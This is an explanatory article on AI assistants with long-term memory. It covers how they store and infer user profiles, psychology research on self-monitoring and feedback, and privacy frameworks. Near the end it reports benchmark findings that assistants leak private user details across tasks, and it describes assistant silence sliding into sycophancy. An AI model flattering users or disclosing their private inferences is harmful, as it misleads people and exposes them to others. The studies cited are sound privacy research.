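# AI assistants with long-term memory that point out users' repeated behaviour

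## How assistants remember people and what pointing out a pattern involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) once started every conversation with no information about the user. Most now have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. Memory is usually on by default. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial assistants, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika among those with default memory, and Mistral's assistant as the exception. An assistant that can draw on months of someone's conversations can now notice that the person keeps returning to the same problem, and tell them so. This would sometimes help and sometimes do harm, depending in large part on what the memory contains.

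Maya, an invented user, opens ten separate conversations over eight weeks to ask for help wording a message to her manager, usually about her workload. She never says she has sent one.

If Maya makes ten requests to an assistant without memory, it handles each one with no record of the others. It writes a draft each time, and someone who read all ten might find no fault in any of them. An assistant with memory has some record of the first nine requests when it receives the tenth. That record could be a single line about a difficult manager, a dated list of her requests, or a paragraph on how she likes to communicate. What the assistant can honestly tell her depends on which kind of record it has.

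Maya wants a message written and isn't trying to describe a habit. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of memory systems that uses synthetic users, treats this as the common situation, in which people focus on the task and reveal longer-term facts about themselves indirectly, through their corrections, constraints and repeated behaviour.

### From a conversation to a stored profile and back

The details vary between companies, but the route from Maya's first request to her tenth reply runs roughly like this:

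1. Maya types a request and the assistant answers. The company keeps the transcript in her chat history.
2. Software picks out what seems worth keeping. Either the model writes a note during the conversation, or a background process reads many conversations and condenses them.
3. The result goes into a store attached to her account. The stored summary that the software later places in the model's input is her memory profile.
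4. When she opens a new conversation, or at some point during it, the software retrieves all or part of that store and puts it next to her new request. Some assistants can also search her old conversations.
5. The model reads the combined text and writes a reply.

Memory normally doesn't change a model's weights, the many numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for memories that have unwanted effects, describes the simplest arrangement with two formulas. The software joins the stored statements about a user, *M*, and the new question, *q*, into one prompt, *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where ‖ means placing one text after the other. The reply *y* is then a sample from the model given that prompt, *y* ~ *f*θ(· | *p*), where θ stands for the weights. Changing *M* can change the reply, but θ is the same for Maya, her manager and everybody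 else.

Separately from memory, a user's chats can affect the model's weights through training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. But all users share the model trained this way, so when ChatGPT brings up Maya's manager, the ordinary explanation is that its input included some text about her manager.

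The model can only use what the software gives it, so an assistant may fail to mention a pattern that is plain in the chat history because the software retrieved only two conversations out of ten. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context from it seems likely to improve the answer. A request for help with wording may not trigger a search through two months of old chats.

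An assistant's user model is everything it assumes about a person, whether written in a memory profile or inferred on the spot. If Maya's tenth request opens with three apologies, the assistant may treat her as anxious and soften its draft, though nothing in her profile mentions anxiety. Even if she deletes a line from her profile, the assistant can still draw the same conclusion from her next message.

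Users also cannot always read the written part in full. *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes visible memory, which users can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. It also distinguishes what users ask an assistant to remember from what the assistant stores unasked. OpenAI describes the summary that ChatGPT shows users as a high-level view that may leave out details.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used a language model to rate how well the conversations behind real ChatGPT memories supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, a recent essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) describes the contents as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant", but these figures suggest that most individual entries restate what the user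 typed. However, the study came out in February 2026, before OpenAI moved to a system that relies much more on condensing many conversations into one account, which probably leaves more room for interpretation. Even in the older figures, about one entry in eleven was weakly supported or unsupported, which matters more for a remark about somebody's character than for a restaurant tip.

### Saved lists, searches and background synthesis

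OpenAI has changed how it carries out step 2, and the changes illustrate the options. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, begins in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of short notes that the model wrote during a conversation. It wrote them only on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The programmer Simon Willison looked at an early version in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”* and found that the model had a tool called "bio". Whatever the model wrote to that tool appeared in its input in future conversations.

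A list like this is easy to read and correct, but it captures patterns poorly. Maya never asks ChatGPT to remember her requests for help with her manager, so her list might include her job title and her dislike of exclamation marks but none of those ten requests. OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT could still recommend Singapore restaurants to a user who had asked for dinner tips there but had since returned home.

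In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through the chat history and writes a synthesis of whatever seems useful, without waiting for an instruction to remember. For about a year the synthesis ran alongside the saved list because, by OpenAI's account, it was never good enough to be used alone. Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) that a much stronger version followed on 4 June 2026. It updates its entries as time passes, so a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of having been there. Users can read and correct a summary, and they can tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

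OpenAI tested its 2025 and 2026 memory systems on prompts that require a fact about the user, a preference or a sense of elapsed time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Accuracy over time matters most for Maya. If she settled things with her manager in week six and mentioned it once, an assistant scoring 75.1% could still easily rely on an old entry and confront her with a problem she no longer has.

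OpenAI also published pairs of replies to the same question, one with memory and one without. In one pair, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and both flash models, recommends a specific trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. The other pairs deal with a Singapore itinerary and a take-out dinner near home. All the pairs are about facts and preferences, and ChatGPT doesn't tell the user anything about their own behaviour in any of them.

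The same background process that makes those replies possible could also record that Maya "often seeks help communicating with her manager". That sentence is true, but compression has removed nearly everything one would want to check: how many times she asked, on which dates, in what words, and whether "often" means ten requests in eight weeks or three on one bad afternoon.

Searching the old conversations themselves avoids that loss. Claude's memory worked this way in September 2025, when Willison described it. Each conversation started blank. When the user referred to the past, the model could call one tool that searched earlier conversations and another that fetched recent ones, and both calls were visible on the screen. For Maya, a search could bring back the requests in her own words. It could also miss a few, because a search returns only what looks relevant. Somebody also has to prompt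 the search, because a model that starts blank has no information suggesting there is anything to look for.

Claude now combines search with a profile. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), categorised entries replaced Claude's daily summary on 10 July 2026. Claude reads and updates these entries during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files, one per topic, which the user can open, edit or delete. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. Several privacy rules limit what a profile can hold. By default, for example, Claude stores nothing about health, beliefs and similar subjects. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that search remains a separate feature on paid plans, with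 citations linking to the original chats. The combination suits pattern claims fairly well, because an entry can suggest that something is recurring and a search can then find the occasions.

Gemini draws on more data from outside the chat window. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets users connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, and their Search and YouTube histories, which Gemini can use along with past chats and standing instructions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the things Gemini generates. In November 2026, Google began to give users a page that shows what Gemini has stored. According to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026), the page sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes. Before that, users could only ask Gemini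 what it had stored, and Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete. After Ellis tried to delete the fact that she had two cats, Gemini could no longer give the number but remembered that she had changed something about cats.

Maya's chats cover only drafting, so they don't show whether she sent anything. An assistant with access to her email (ChatGPT can connect to Gmail too) might discover that she sent four of the ten drafts. It might also find nothing, because she pasted them into the office chat program or said it in person.

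### Four things an assistant might say

Pattern confrontation means telling a person that they repeat a behaviour, based on evidence from several conversations. It need not be harsh, and a friendly half-sentence at the end of a draft would count.

A mild version is already available. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched on 9 July 2026, that shows people how they use Claude. It reports on topics, busy hours and habits, such as reworking email drafts in one's own voice, and suggests things to try. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* says the aim is to reflect people's patterns back to them "without judgment". Claude builds the recap only when the user opens the page, so anyone who reads it has chosen to. Maya has asked only for help with a message, so anything the assistant tells her about herself goes beyond her request.

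Suppose Maya makes her tenth request. The assistant could recall a fact: "You mentioned that your manager prefers short messages, so I've kept this to four lines." This requires only one reliable statement from an earlier conversation, provided it is still true. The assistant needs hardly any extra permission, because Maya supplied the detail while asking for the same kind of help and would expect the assistant to use it. If the detail is wrong, she can correct it and move on. Recall alone is not pattern confrontation, because the assistant doesn't point out anything she does repeatedly.

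To say accurately "This is the tenth time you've asked me about a message to your manager", an assistant needs a nearly complete record and a rule for what counts. The rule must settle, for example, whether to include a request about a holiday form that goes to the same manager, or a second attempt on the same evening. The total also leaves out deleted chats and anything the user did with another assistant. Anthropic warns that the proportions in its recap can be off and that each recap covers only one account, so a person with two accounts gets two partial recaps.

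Maya also needs more goodwill to accept a count than to accept simple recall. She told the assistant about each occasion but never gave it the total, which she may not have known herself. Ten requests that were each unremarkable can add up to a pattern she would rather not hear about while writing an email. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that even a high-level summary can reveal sensitive patterns, and its recap never attaches counts or percentages to distressing topics.

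The assistant can also interpret the pattern, for example by telling Maya, "You avoid conflict." Her ten requests fit that interpretation, but they fit several others equally well. She may have sent every message and seen no reason to report back. Her manager may punish complaints, in which case holding back is sensible. She may be writing in her second language and want the tone checked, or she may use drafting to calm down and be satisfied with messages she never sends. To choose between these explanations, the assistant would need to know what happened after each conversation and how she behaves with people other than this manager. More requests of the same kind would not provide that information.

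The permission is harder to come by too, because the subject has shifted from what Maya did to what she is like. Microsoft learned this early with its Bing assistant. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin's recollection that the plan had been to let people see and edit their profiles, until users met descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" and objected. The team hid the profiles. (Hiding a judgement from someone is, of course, not the same as refraining from making it.)

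An assistant can easily slip from counting into interpreting by accident. It has no evidence for the second half of "You've asked me ten times and you still haven't sent it," although the whole sentence sounds like a count. Its records show only that Maya has not reported sending anything. The word "still" also implies that she ought to have sent it by now.

The last of the four acts is to recommend a change: "Stop redrafting and ask for a meeting this week." For this advice to be worth following, the assistant must be roughly right about why Maya keeps redrafting, even if it doesn't tell her. It also needs to know much that an interpretation of her behaviour can't supply, such as what she wants from her job, what she stands to lose if the meeting goes badly, and whether a meeting would work better than a message with this manager. Recommending a change requires more permission than the other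 three acts, because Maya asked for help with her own plan and the assistant is proposing a different one.

Some recommendations need much less evidence and consent than this. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* describes a reporter who was writing on the cost of running AI models and had asked Claude several times to track down statements by executives. The dashboard detected the pattern and suggested setting up a reusable fact-checking routine, without commenting on the reporter's personality. That suggestion needs little evidence or consent, because a bad one wastes only a moment's reading. For all four acts, how much is needed depends on what is at stake. But for any one subject, such as fact-checking or Maya's dealings with her manager, each act has the requirements of the one before it and adds some of its own.

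The assistant has reason to speak up because Maya may not be able to see the pattern in any single conversation, even if it is obvious across ten. If the assistant sees it and keeps polishing drafts, it may be helping her put off the thing she wants to do. Such silence can become sycophancy, where an assistant goes along with a user when the facts call for disagreement. If the messages really are leading to nothing, she would probably rather hear it in week four than in week eight. But the assistant also has reason to stay silent, because it sees only her requests, not their outcomes, and may be wrong. A wrong remark could be harder to dismiss from something that appears to know her well than from a stranger. Even a correct remark may make her feel watched, so that she stops asking for help that was doing her some good. She may also have noticed the pattern long ago and have her reasons.

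## Whether being shown one's own patterns changes behaviour

The case for telling Maya about her ten requests assumes that people are more likely to change a repeated behaviour once they notice it. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for decades, mostly on people trying to lose weight, exercise more or control an illness. On average, tracking progress helps people reach their goals by a modest amount. Feedback from someone else also helps on average, but in a large minority of cases it makes performance worse. None of these studies involved an assistant that brings up a pattern unasked, so how far they apply to Maya depends on the details.

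### The missing comparison

Control theory, which the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out in 1982, describes pursuing a goal as a loop. A person periodically compares their current behaviour, or its results, with the goal. If they find a gap, they act to close it or change the goal, and later they compare again. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, give the example of someone who aims to lose two pounds a week. A dieter who tracks calories is better able to decide whether to have a second helping.

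Self-regulation fails if people never compare their behaviour with their goal. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, female dieters tasted chocolates and could eat as many as they needed to judge them. Some left their wrappers on the table, while others dropped them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. Those who left wrappers on the table ate fewer chocolates, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten.

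Maya sees only her current draft, and finishing it may feel like progress. If she wants to talk to her manager about her workload, it would be useful to compare that aim with what she has done about it in eight weeks. An assistant with a dated record could help her make that comparison, which is the step an outside observer can most plausibly supply.

The observer can't supply the standard, though. Control theory gives no reason to expect a change in someone who learns that she has asked for ten drafts and sees nothing wrong with that. It also allows for more than one sensible response to a gap between behaviour and standard. Maya might look at the eight weeks, conclude that this manager will never budge, and drop the idea. Her self-regulation would have worked, even if an assistant recorded a failure because she sent nothing.

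### What trials of self-monitoring found

Self-monitoring means recording or checking one's own behaviour or progress towards a goal. Harkin and colleagues combined 138 studies that randomly assigned adults to a programme that encouraged self-monitoring or to a comparison group. They included only studies that measured both how often people monitored themselves and how well they did at their goals. This excluded many trials but let the reviewers check whether the programmes had increased monitoring. The analyses covered 19,951 people for monitoring and 18,398 for goal attainment.

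The programmes had a very large effect on how often people monitored (d+ = 1.98) and a smaller one on whether they reached their goals (d+ = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The plus sign means that *d* is averaged across studies, with larger studies given more weight.

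If results in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect of 0.40 means the average person in the monitoring group does better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A person picked at random from the monitoring group would do better than one picked at random from the comparison group about 61% of the time. That is a useful gain from something as cheap as a diary, but many people who monitor themselves still do worse than people who don't.

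The true figure may be lower, because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. A standard correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.19, which would reduce that 61% to about 55%. Harkin and colleagues think 0.19 is too low, because the method can overcorrect when results differ greatly between studies, as they did here. They also point out that the nine unpublished studies had almost the same average effect as the published ones. The 70 studies with at least 35 people in each group had an average effect of 0.33. A fair estimate seems to be between 0.2 and 0.4.

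Many of the programmes did several things at once, so a gain in goal attainment doesn't by itself show that monitoring was responsible. The reviewers tested this with the 21 studies (1,995 people) for which they could obtain the correlation between monitoring and attainment. The programmes predicted more monitoring, and more monitoring predicted better attainment. When the reviewers included both the programme and the frequency of monitoring in one regression, the programme's own effect shrank, as one would expect if monitoring produced part of the benefit. But the analysis compared whole studies rather than individuals, so other differences between the studies could explain some of this result.

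People changed what they monitored, and not much else. Someone who wants to lose weight can keep track of a behaviour, such as snacking, or of an outcome, such as weight. The two had quite different effects:

| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour (d+) | Effect on outcomes (d+) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.79 | 0.14 (interval includes zero) |
| Outcomes | 0.17 (interval includes zero) | 0.62 |

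The assistant can count Maya's requests for drafts but not whether she speaks to her manager, which may be what she wants to change. If people mostly change whatever gets counted, pointing out that she has made ten requests might only lead her to make fewer. She could become self-conscious, stop asking and still say nothing to her manager, and in the assistant's records this would look like a success.

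Monitoring also worked better when other people knew about it. The effect was 0.55 when people monitored in public, for example by weighing themselves in a class, 0.47 when they reported their results to somebody, and 0.19 when they kept the results private. Writing the information down helped too (0.43, against 0.29 without a record). An assistant with memory keeps a record, but participants in these trials mostly kept their own. It is also unclear whether telling a chatbot counts as telling somebody. Harkin and colleagues suggest that publicity may work through commitment, accountability, the wish to look good or the wish to please the researchers, and users may feel little of this towards software.

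Some of the other results are more encouraging for assistants. People did about as well when they received information on their progress without any effort as when they looked for it. Programmes without face-to-face contact had an average effect of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for those that researchers delivered. Programmes also did better when they added goal setting, an action plan or feedback, and immediate feedback on behaviour helped more than other kinds. Pointing out the gap between a person's behaviour and their goal, the closest thing in the review to pattern confrontation, also helped. But it was added to a programme of self-monitoring towards a known goal, and Maya has no such programme.

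The effect of monitoring also varied widely by subject. It was 0.66 in studies of depression and 0.59 for physical activity, but 0.23 for diet and almost zero for people's use of healthcare. Only one of the 138 studies was about something other than health (how people spent their time), so they provide little evidence about behaviour such as putting off a conversation at work.

Monitoring can backfire. Harkin and colleagues mention a trial in which people used a meter to track their exposure to ultraviolet light. They spent more time in the sun, took fewer precautions and got more sunburn than people without a meter. Perhaps the readings reassured them that they could stay out longer. A count can reassure in the same way. Maya might take "ten drafts in eight weeks" as proof of how hard she has been trying.

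More recent research on apps and wearable devices hasn't found a bigger effect. *Digital versus nondigital behavioral interventions on cardiovascular risk reduction* (2025) combined 34 randomised trials with 17,389 participants and found no significant difference between digital and non-digital programmes on 11 risk factors for heart disease. Both groups had a programme of some kind, so the result means that going digital added little overall, not that the digital programmes failed. Some subgroups showed gains, such as about two-thirds of a kilogram of extra weight loss from digital diet programmes.

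*Digital Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior Interventions for Community-Living Adults* (2025) summarised five earlier reviews of programmes that commonly used self-monitoring and feedback. Two reported significant increases in physical activity and three had mixed results. Only one reported a significant fall in time spent sitting. All five reviews were of low or critically low quality. The trials tested whole programmes, so they can't show what an automatic message about one's own behaviour does by itself, but their results make it hard to argue that better technology has already overcome the limits of a paper diary.

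### Why feedback sometimes makes things worse

A remark from an assistant is a feedback intervention, meaning information about a person's behaviour or performance that comes from someone or something else. It isn't really self-monitoring, because the user does none of the recording or checking. The results are less encouraging in the best-known review of feedback interventions, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996).

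"The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance" (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by d = 0.41, nearly the same as Harkin and colleagues later found for self-monitoring. But in more than a third of the effects, people who received feedback did worse than people who didn't.

A rough calculation suggests that the negative effects aren't just noise from small studies. Each effect is based on about 39 observations on average. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41 and every comparison had 39 observations, chance alone would push only about one result in ten below zero. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error couldn't explain the negative effects, and neither could whether the feedback was good or bad news.

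Kluger and DeNisi base their explanation on control theory. People have many standards, from how to carry out details of a task to who they want to be, and can attend to only a few gaps between their behaviour and those standards at a time. Feedback shifts their attention among three levels. At the lowest, people think about how to do the task; at the next, about how hard to work at it; and at the highest, about matters beyond the task, including themselves. In Kluger and DeNisi's account, feedback becomes less effective as attention moves up towards the self.

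Maya's case has examples of each level. "Your request doesn't appear until the third paragraph" directs her attention to the draft, and "You wanted to send this by Friday, and it's Thursday" directs it to her effort. "You avoid conflict" directs it to herself, and she may well spend the next ten minutes wondering whether it's true, whether her sister would agree, and what else the assistant thinks of her, instead of writing the message.

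An assistant's wording doesn't determine whether users take a remark as feedback about a task or about themselves. Someone who already worries about being timid may hear "this is the tenth time" as a judgment of her character, even though the remark only states a count.

It is harder to say how reliable this theory is. Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary, and they found that the nature of the task also changed the results in ways that nobody yet understood well. The studies measured task performance, where people usually agree on what counts as doing better, and there is no such standard for Maya's relationship with her manager. But the basic result doesn't depend on the theory. *Feedback Interventions*, a short later article by Kluger and DeNisi, describes feedback as a double-edged sword, and anyone who designs an assistant to give it should expect some users to end up worse off.

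### Why people avoid looking

Checking progress is useful, but people often don't do it without encouragement. *'The Ostrich Problem'* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) collects examples of people who avoid or reject information about goals that matter to them. In one survey of Britons who worried about money every day, only 10% checked their finances at least once a month. Many people with diabetes don't regularly test their blood sugar, even though the test is quick and helps them control the illness. One patient said the meter was "telling me I'm being bad" and put it away for the day.

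Webb and colleagues explain this as a conflict between motives. People want accurate information and want to improve, but they also want to think well of themselves and want new information to fit how they already see themselves. That last motive can lead people to reject even flattering news. If Maya thinks of herself as blunt, she may dismiss "you avoid conflict" because it doesn't sound like her, whatever the evidence.

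Chang, Webb and Benn (2017), in *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?*, asked 288 people to recall a time when they hadn't checked their progress towards a goal, and to rate possible reasons. About half the goals concerned work or study. People agreed most with the reasons that the information would force them to change their beliefs about themselves or their situation, and that it would oblige them to do something they didn't want to do. Practical obstacles, such as trouble finding the information, were rated much lower.

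People aren't always good at explaining their own behaviour, so the researchers ran a second study. They surveyed 634 people who were trying to lose weight, then offered them an online calculator that would supposedly show whether they were on course. Some of the same emotional reasons predicted who declined, as did how much control people felt they had over their weight and whether they doubted that information on their progress was accurate or useful.

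This research can support either side of the argument about Maya. Perhaps she hasn't added up her ten requests because she would rather not know, and the assistant could tell her something valuable that she would never look up. But the motives that keep people from checking also help them reject what they hear. Showing her the total saves her the effort of looking but doesn't reduce her dread of what follows, and if she has reason to doubt the count, she can easily dismiss it.

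Avoidance is not always a mistake. Webb and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were far from a goal exaggerated their progress, which helped them keep trying. Beginners in particular seem to benefit from hearing what they have done right. Maya's belief that she is making progress with these drafts might be wrong but still keep her from giving up. In that case, an accurate remark could discourage her, even if it is worth making.

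Tracking can also cause distress. Control theory predicts that people feel bad when they progress more slowly than they wanted. For someone with a chronic illness, each reading can also be a reminder of being ill. The physician Lucy Candib, whom Webb and colleagues quote, wrote that monitoring blood glucose "throws it in your face". The bad feeling may be useful if a person sees the gap between their actual and desired progress and can do something about it, but otherwise they may ruminate without getting any closer to solving the problem.

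The trials of self-monitoring don't help much in judging how common this is, because they measured whether people reached their goals. A participant who lost weight and was miserable throughout would count as a success. But the large average effect in studies of depression suggests that self-monitoring doesn't generally make people feel worse. The risk probably depends on what people monitor and whether they can change it. An assistant should therefore be more careful about raising a problem that Maya's manager controls than her habit of writing long emails.

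### How much of this applies to an assistant's remark

These trials support pattern confrontation only if a remark from an assistant would affect Maya the way a food diary or a pedometer affected the participants. That comparison is reasonable for some remarks and easy to refute for others.

People who joined a trial about weight or blood pressure had mostly accepted that they wanted to lower it. Maya has asked for help with wording. The assistant may guess, perhaps rightly, that she really wants to confront her manager about her workload, but if she only wants to sound professional in writing, there is no gap between her goal and her behaviour to point out. An assistant can deal with this fairly easily by asking what she hopes will happen.

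Participants also knew about the data, because in most cases they had collected it themselves. Someone who steps on a scale every morning knows what the number measures and when it might be off. Maya never set out to record anything, and she can't easily tell which conversations were counted in a total of ten. The weight-loss calculator study suggests that this matters for more than her privacy, because people are more inclined to avoid information they doubt.

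Whether the assistant has measured the right thing depends on the pattern. Maya's conversations show only her preparation for what she might do. Suppose another user, Daniel, wants to stop working in the evenings but keeps opening work conversations at eleven at night. Those conversations are the behaviour he wants to change, so counting them would measure it directly, although the count would miss any evening when he worked without the assistant.

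The remark also has to tell people something they don't know. In trials, the programmes increased the frequency of monitoring far less when the comparison group already did some monitoring (0.68) than when it did none (3.34). If Maya has been counting the weeks herself, the assistant's remark is awkward and tells her nothing new. She must also be able to act on it. Adding a plan of action made self-monitoring more effective, which suggests that a remark without a next step loses some of the benefit.

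The best-supported version is one that Maya sets up herself. For example, in week one she might tell the assistant, "I want to raise my workload with my manager this month. Each time I come back, ask me whether I've done it." She has chosen the goal and knows what the assistant will track. The question is also about the behaviour that matters, and her answers give the assistant information missing from its records. This is close to the self-monitoring in the trials, though even here the expected benefit is modest. Anthropic's dashboard of a user's habits is partly similar, because people choose to open it, but looking at a page about one's habits isn't the same as setting a goal.

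The evidence applies less directly to a count that the user didn't request. Maya may not share the goal that the count implies, and she didn't know that anyone was counting. The trials don't show that the count would help her, though it might, since it is specific and she can check some of it against her memory.

These studies give almost no support for an assistant telling Maya, "You avoid conflict." She didn't set a goal of becoming less avoidant or agree to have her character assessed, and the remark gives her no specific behaviour to track. It also directs her attention to herself, which is where Kluger and DeNisi found feedback to be least effective. Such a remark may still help, and it sometimes helps a great deal when it comes from a good friend or therapist. But a friend has usually seen how she behaves with other people, and a therapist's client has come to talk about herself.

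## Deciding what may be remembered, inferred and mentioned

Before an assistant can tell Maya about a pattern, a company has to keep her conversations and software has to combine them. Either step can harm her even if the assistant never mentions the pattern. Someone else might see the result, the company might use it to choose advertisements, or the assistant might treat her differently without telling her.

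### How harmless remarks add up

Suppose Maya also uses the assistant at home. Over two months she asks for dinners under £2 a head, the value of a used bicycle, how to cancel a gym membership, and whether employers usually pay early before a bank holiday. She wouldn't mind a stranger reading any one of these requests. Together they suggest that she is short of money, which she has told nobody. They would also fit someone saving for a deposit on a flat. Other sets of harmless requests could suggest an illness or a failing relationship.

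People tend to protect their privacy by deciding whether to share each piece of information. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Several would rather seek support from the companion than from people they knew, but they still held things back. One shared secrets in the "medium range" and kept the deepest ones private. Many also felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with their data. Users can hold back a secret by not typing it, but this doesn't help if the assistant infers it from their behaviour. Maya never types "I'm short of money", so she doesn't get to decide whether to share it.

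Software that screens each message for sensitive content has the same problem. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in another conversation, and later finds a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The three conversations reveal that the user is going to counselling only when they are combined.

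The researchers wrote 288 synthetic cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems. They then gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts. The assistant stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the full conversations. A case counted only if at least two of three answers gave the secret away.

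The model that wrote these answers was small, so the rates may not hold for a leading assistant, but the reason for the leaks probably still applies. The leaks came largely from connections between facts, which don't exist yet when the software stores the first fact. In one memory system, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% when the researchers removed the names and labels that tied separate records to the same person but left the service, place and date in view. Checking the finished answer worked much better than warning the model beforehand. In the two systems where Yang and colleagues tried both, a filter on the answers cut disclosure to almost nothing, while a stronger privacy instruction roughly halved it in one and barely changed it in the other.

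The secrets in this test can be deduced from the evidence with certainty. A pattern in somebody's life usually supports only a guess, so the assistant can also do harm by being wrong. For example, it might conclude that Maya is broke when she is saving for a flat, and she would have no reason to check for that mistake.

### Permission to store, to infer and to mention

A user might let an assistant keep their chats without wanting it to draw conclusions from them, or accept a conclusion that improves its answers without wanting to hear it. Remembering, inferring and mentioning are therefore separate permissions, and current settings cover them unevenly. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes references to a piece of information less likely, but OpenAI explains that it doesn't delete the original source. Claude has a default rule against storing health information, but a model that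 can search old chats could still infer an illness while writing a reply.

Inference is the hardest of the three to control, because deleting a stored entry doesn't prevent it. An assistant that infers Maya is short of money might leave a paid course out of its suggestions without her ever knowing. A conclusion can therefore do harm even if the assistant promises not to mention it. Sometimes Maya would be better off hearing the conclusion, because then she could correct it.

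### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to decide which uses of information are acceptable. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist, but not with her employer.

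The later version of the theory describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

Suppose that, in several late-night chats, Maya tells the assistant that she is sleeping badly and that her husband has moved into the spare room. The next morning, she shares her screen with a colleague while the assistant helps them plan a project. It writes, "Things have been hard at home, so I've kept your tasks light this week." This is plainly a violation, even if the assistant meant to sound kind. The recipient has changed, because her colleague also reads a message addressed only to Maya. The terms have changed too, because she confided in the assistant for comfort, not to get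 a lighter workload.

The case is less clear if Maya is working alone. Nissenbaum's theory is mostly about information that reaches other people, and here Maya receives only what she said. The remark could be tactless without being a breach of privacy. But she had kept her marriage out of her working day, and the assistant brought it in. A friend who heard the same story over a drink wouldn't raise it during a budget meeting, even if only Maya could hear.

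An assistant usually can't tell whether anyone else is looking at the screen. During a work task, it is safer for the assistant to assume that somebody might be, and to leave out observations from personal chats unless the user asks for them. The assistant would occasionally withhold a useful remark, but it could still make that remark later in a personal chat.

The theory has a weakness here because it relies on settled norms. Doctors and patients have had a long time to develop theirs, but assistants with memory have been around for only a few years, and people disagree about what these assistants should do. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better, but somebody still has to judge whether it does.

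### Whether models respect the setting

When Maya asks for a message to her manager, the model has to decide which stored details about her belong in it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten synthetic users, who have an average of 147 personal details and about 46 tasks each, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and judged which details were necessary and which were inappropriate for each task. The researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed.

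Each model received all of a user's details and wrote every message five times. A violation is a detail that the model should have withheld in a task but disclosed at least once. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
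| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's 25% is the share of details it leaked at least once across all its tasks, not the share of messages that contained a leak. This share can only grow with use. If a detail has probability *p* of leaking in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability of at least one leak in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, that is 33% over 40 messages. GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after doing each task five times. This is a harsh way to score a model, but it suits an assistant that somebody may use for years, because Maya can't take back what her manager has read.

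The models often picked the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, along with some it didn't need. More strangely, one message told an emergency department about a withheld $3,500 bonus, and another gave an HR department the case number of a divorce. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the violations but also made the messages less complete. Letting a model reason before it answered helped, with little downside.

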